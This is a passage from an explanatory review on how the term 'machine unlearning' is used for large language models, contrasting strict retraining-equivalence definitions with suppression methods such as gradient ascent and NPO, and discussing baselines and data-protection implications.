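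### What the word "unlearning" should promise

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely defined forget set. They would call other methods something else, such as suppression, editing or alignment. In the slides for their conference talk, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), they advise researchers who only control outputs to "name it" and not claim deletion.

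*SoK* keeps the broad term but divides methods by what their designers intended. It classes gradient ascent and NPO as "removal-intended" because their designers wanted to reverse the training, but *Position* classes them as suppression because they directly lower the probability of certain outputs and guarantee nothing about the rest of the model. The relearning experiments mostly support *Position*'s label. *SoK* also discusses evidence that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression, and asks whether true removal is achievable or even necessary. It suggests that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas other uses may not.

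Critics of the strict definition usually object that nobody can afford to retrain a very large model just to have a reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that this difficulty doesn't change the goal. They suggest comparing the unlearned model with the best available substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the forget set was added, and stating what that substitute leaves out. Researchers without a substitute can still claim that their model doesn't disclose the information.

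Yoon and colleagues consider it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each comes with a stated guarantee and a baseline. This would help someone who has asked a company to delete their data, because they can't tell whether "We have unlearned your record" means that the company retrained the model or that the model now refuses to discuss the record.

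Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that many policy aims need more than either removal or suppression alone. For example, CommonCanvas can still generate images of Mickey Mouse despite its restricted training data, so it would also need a filter to block them.
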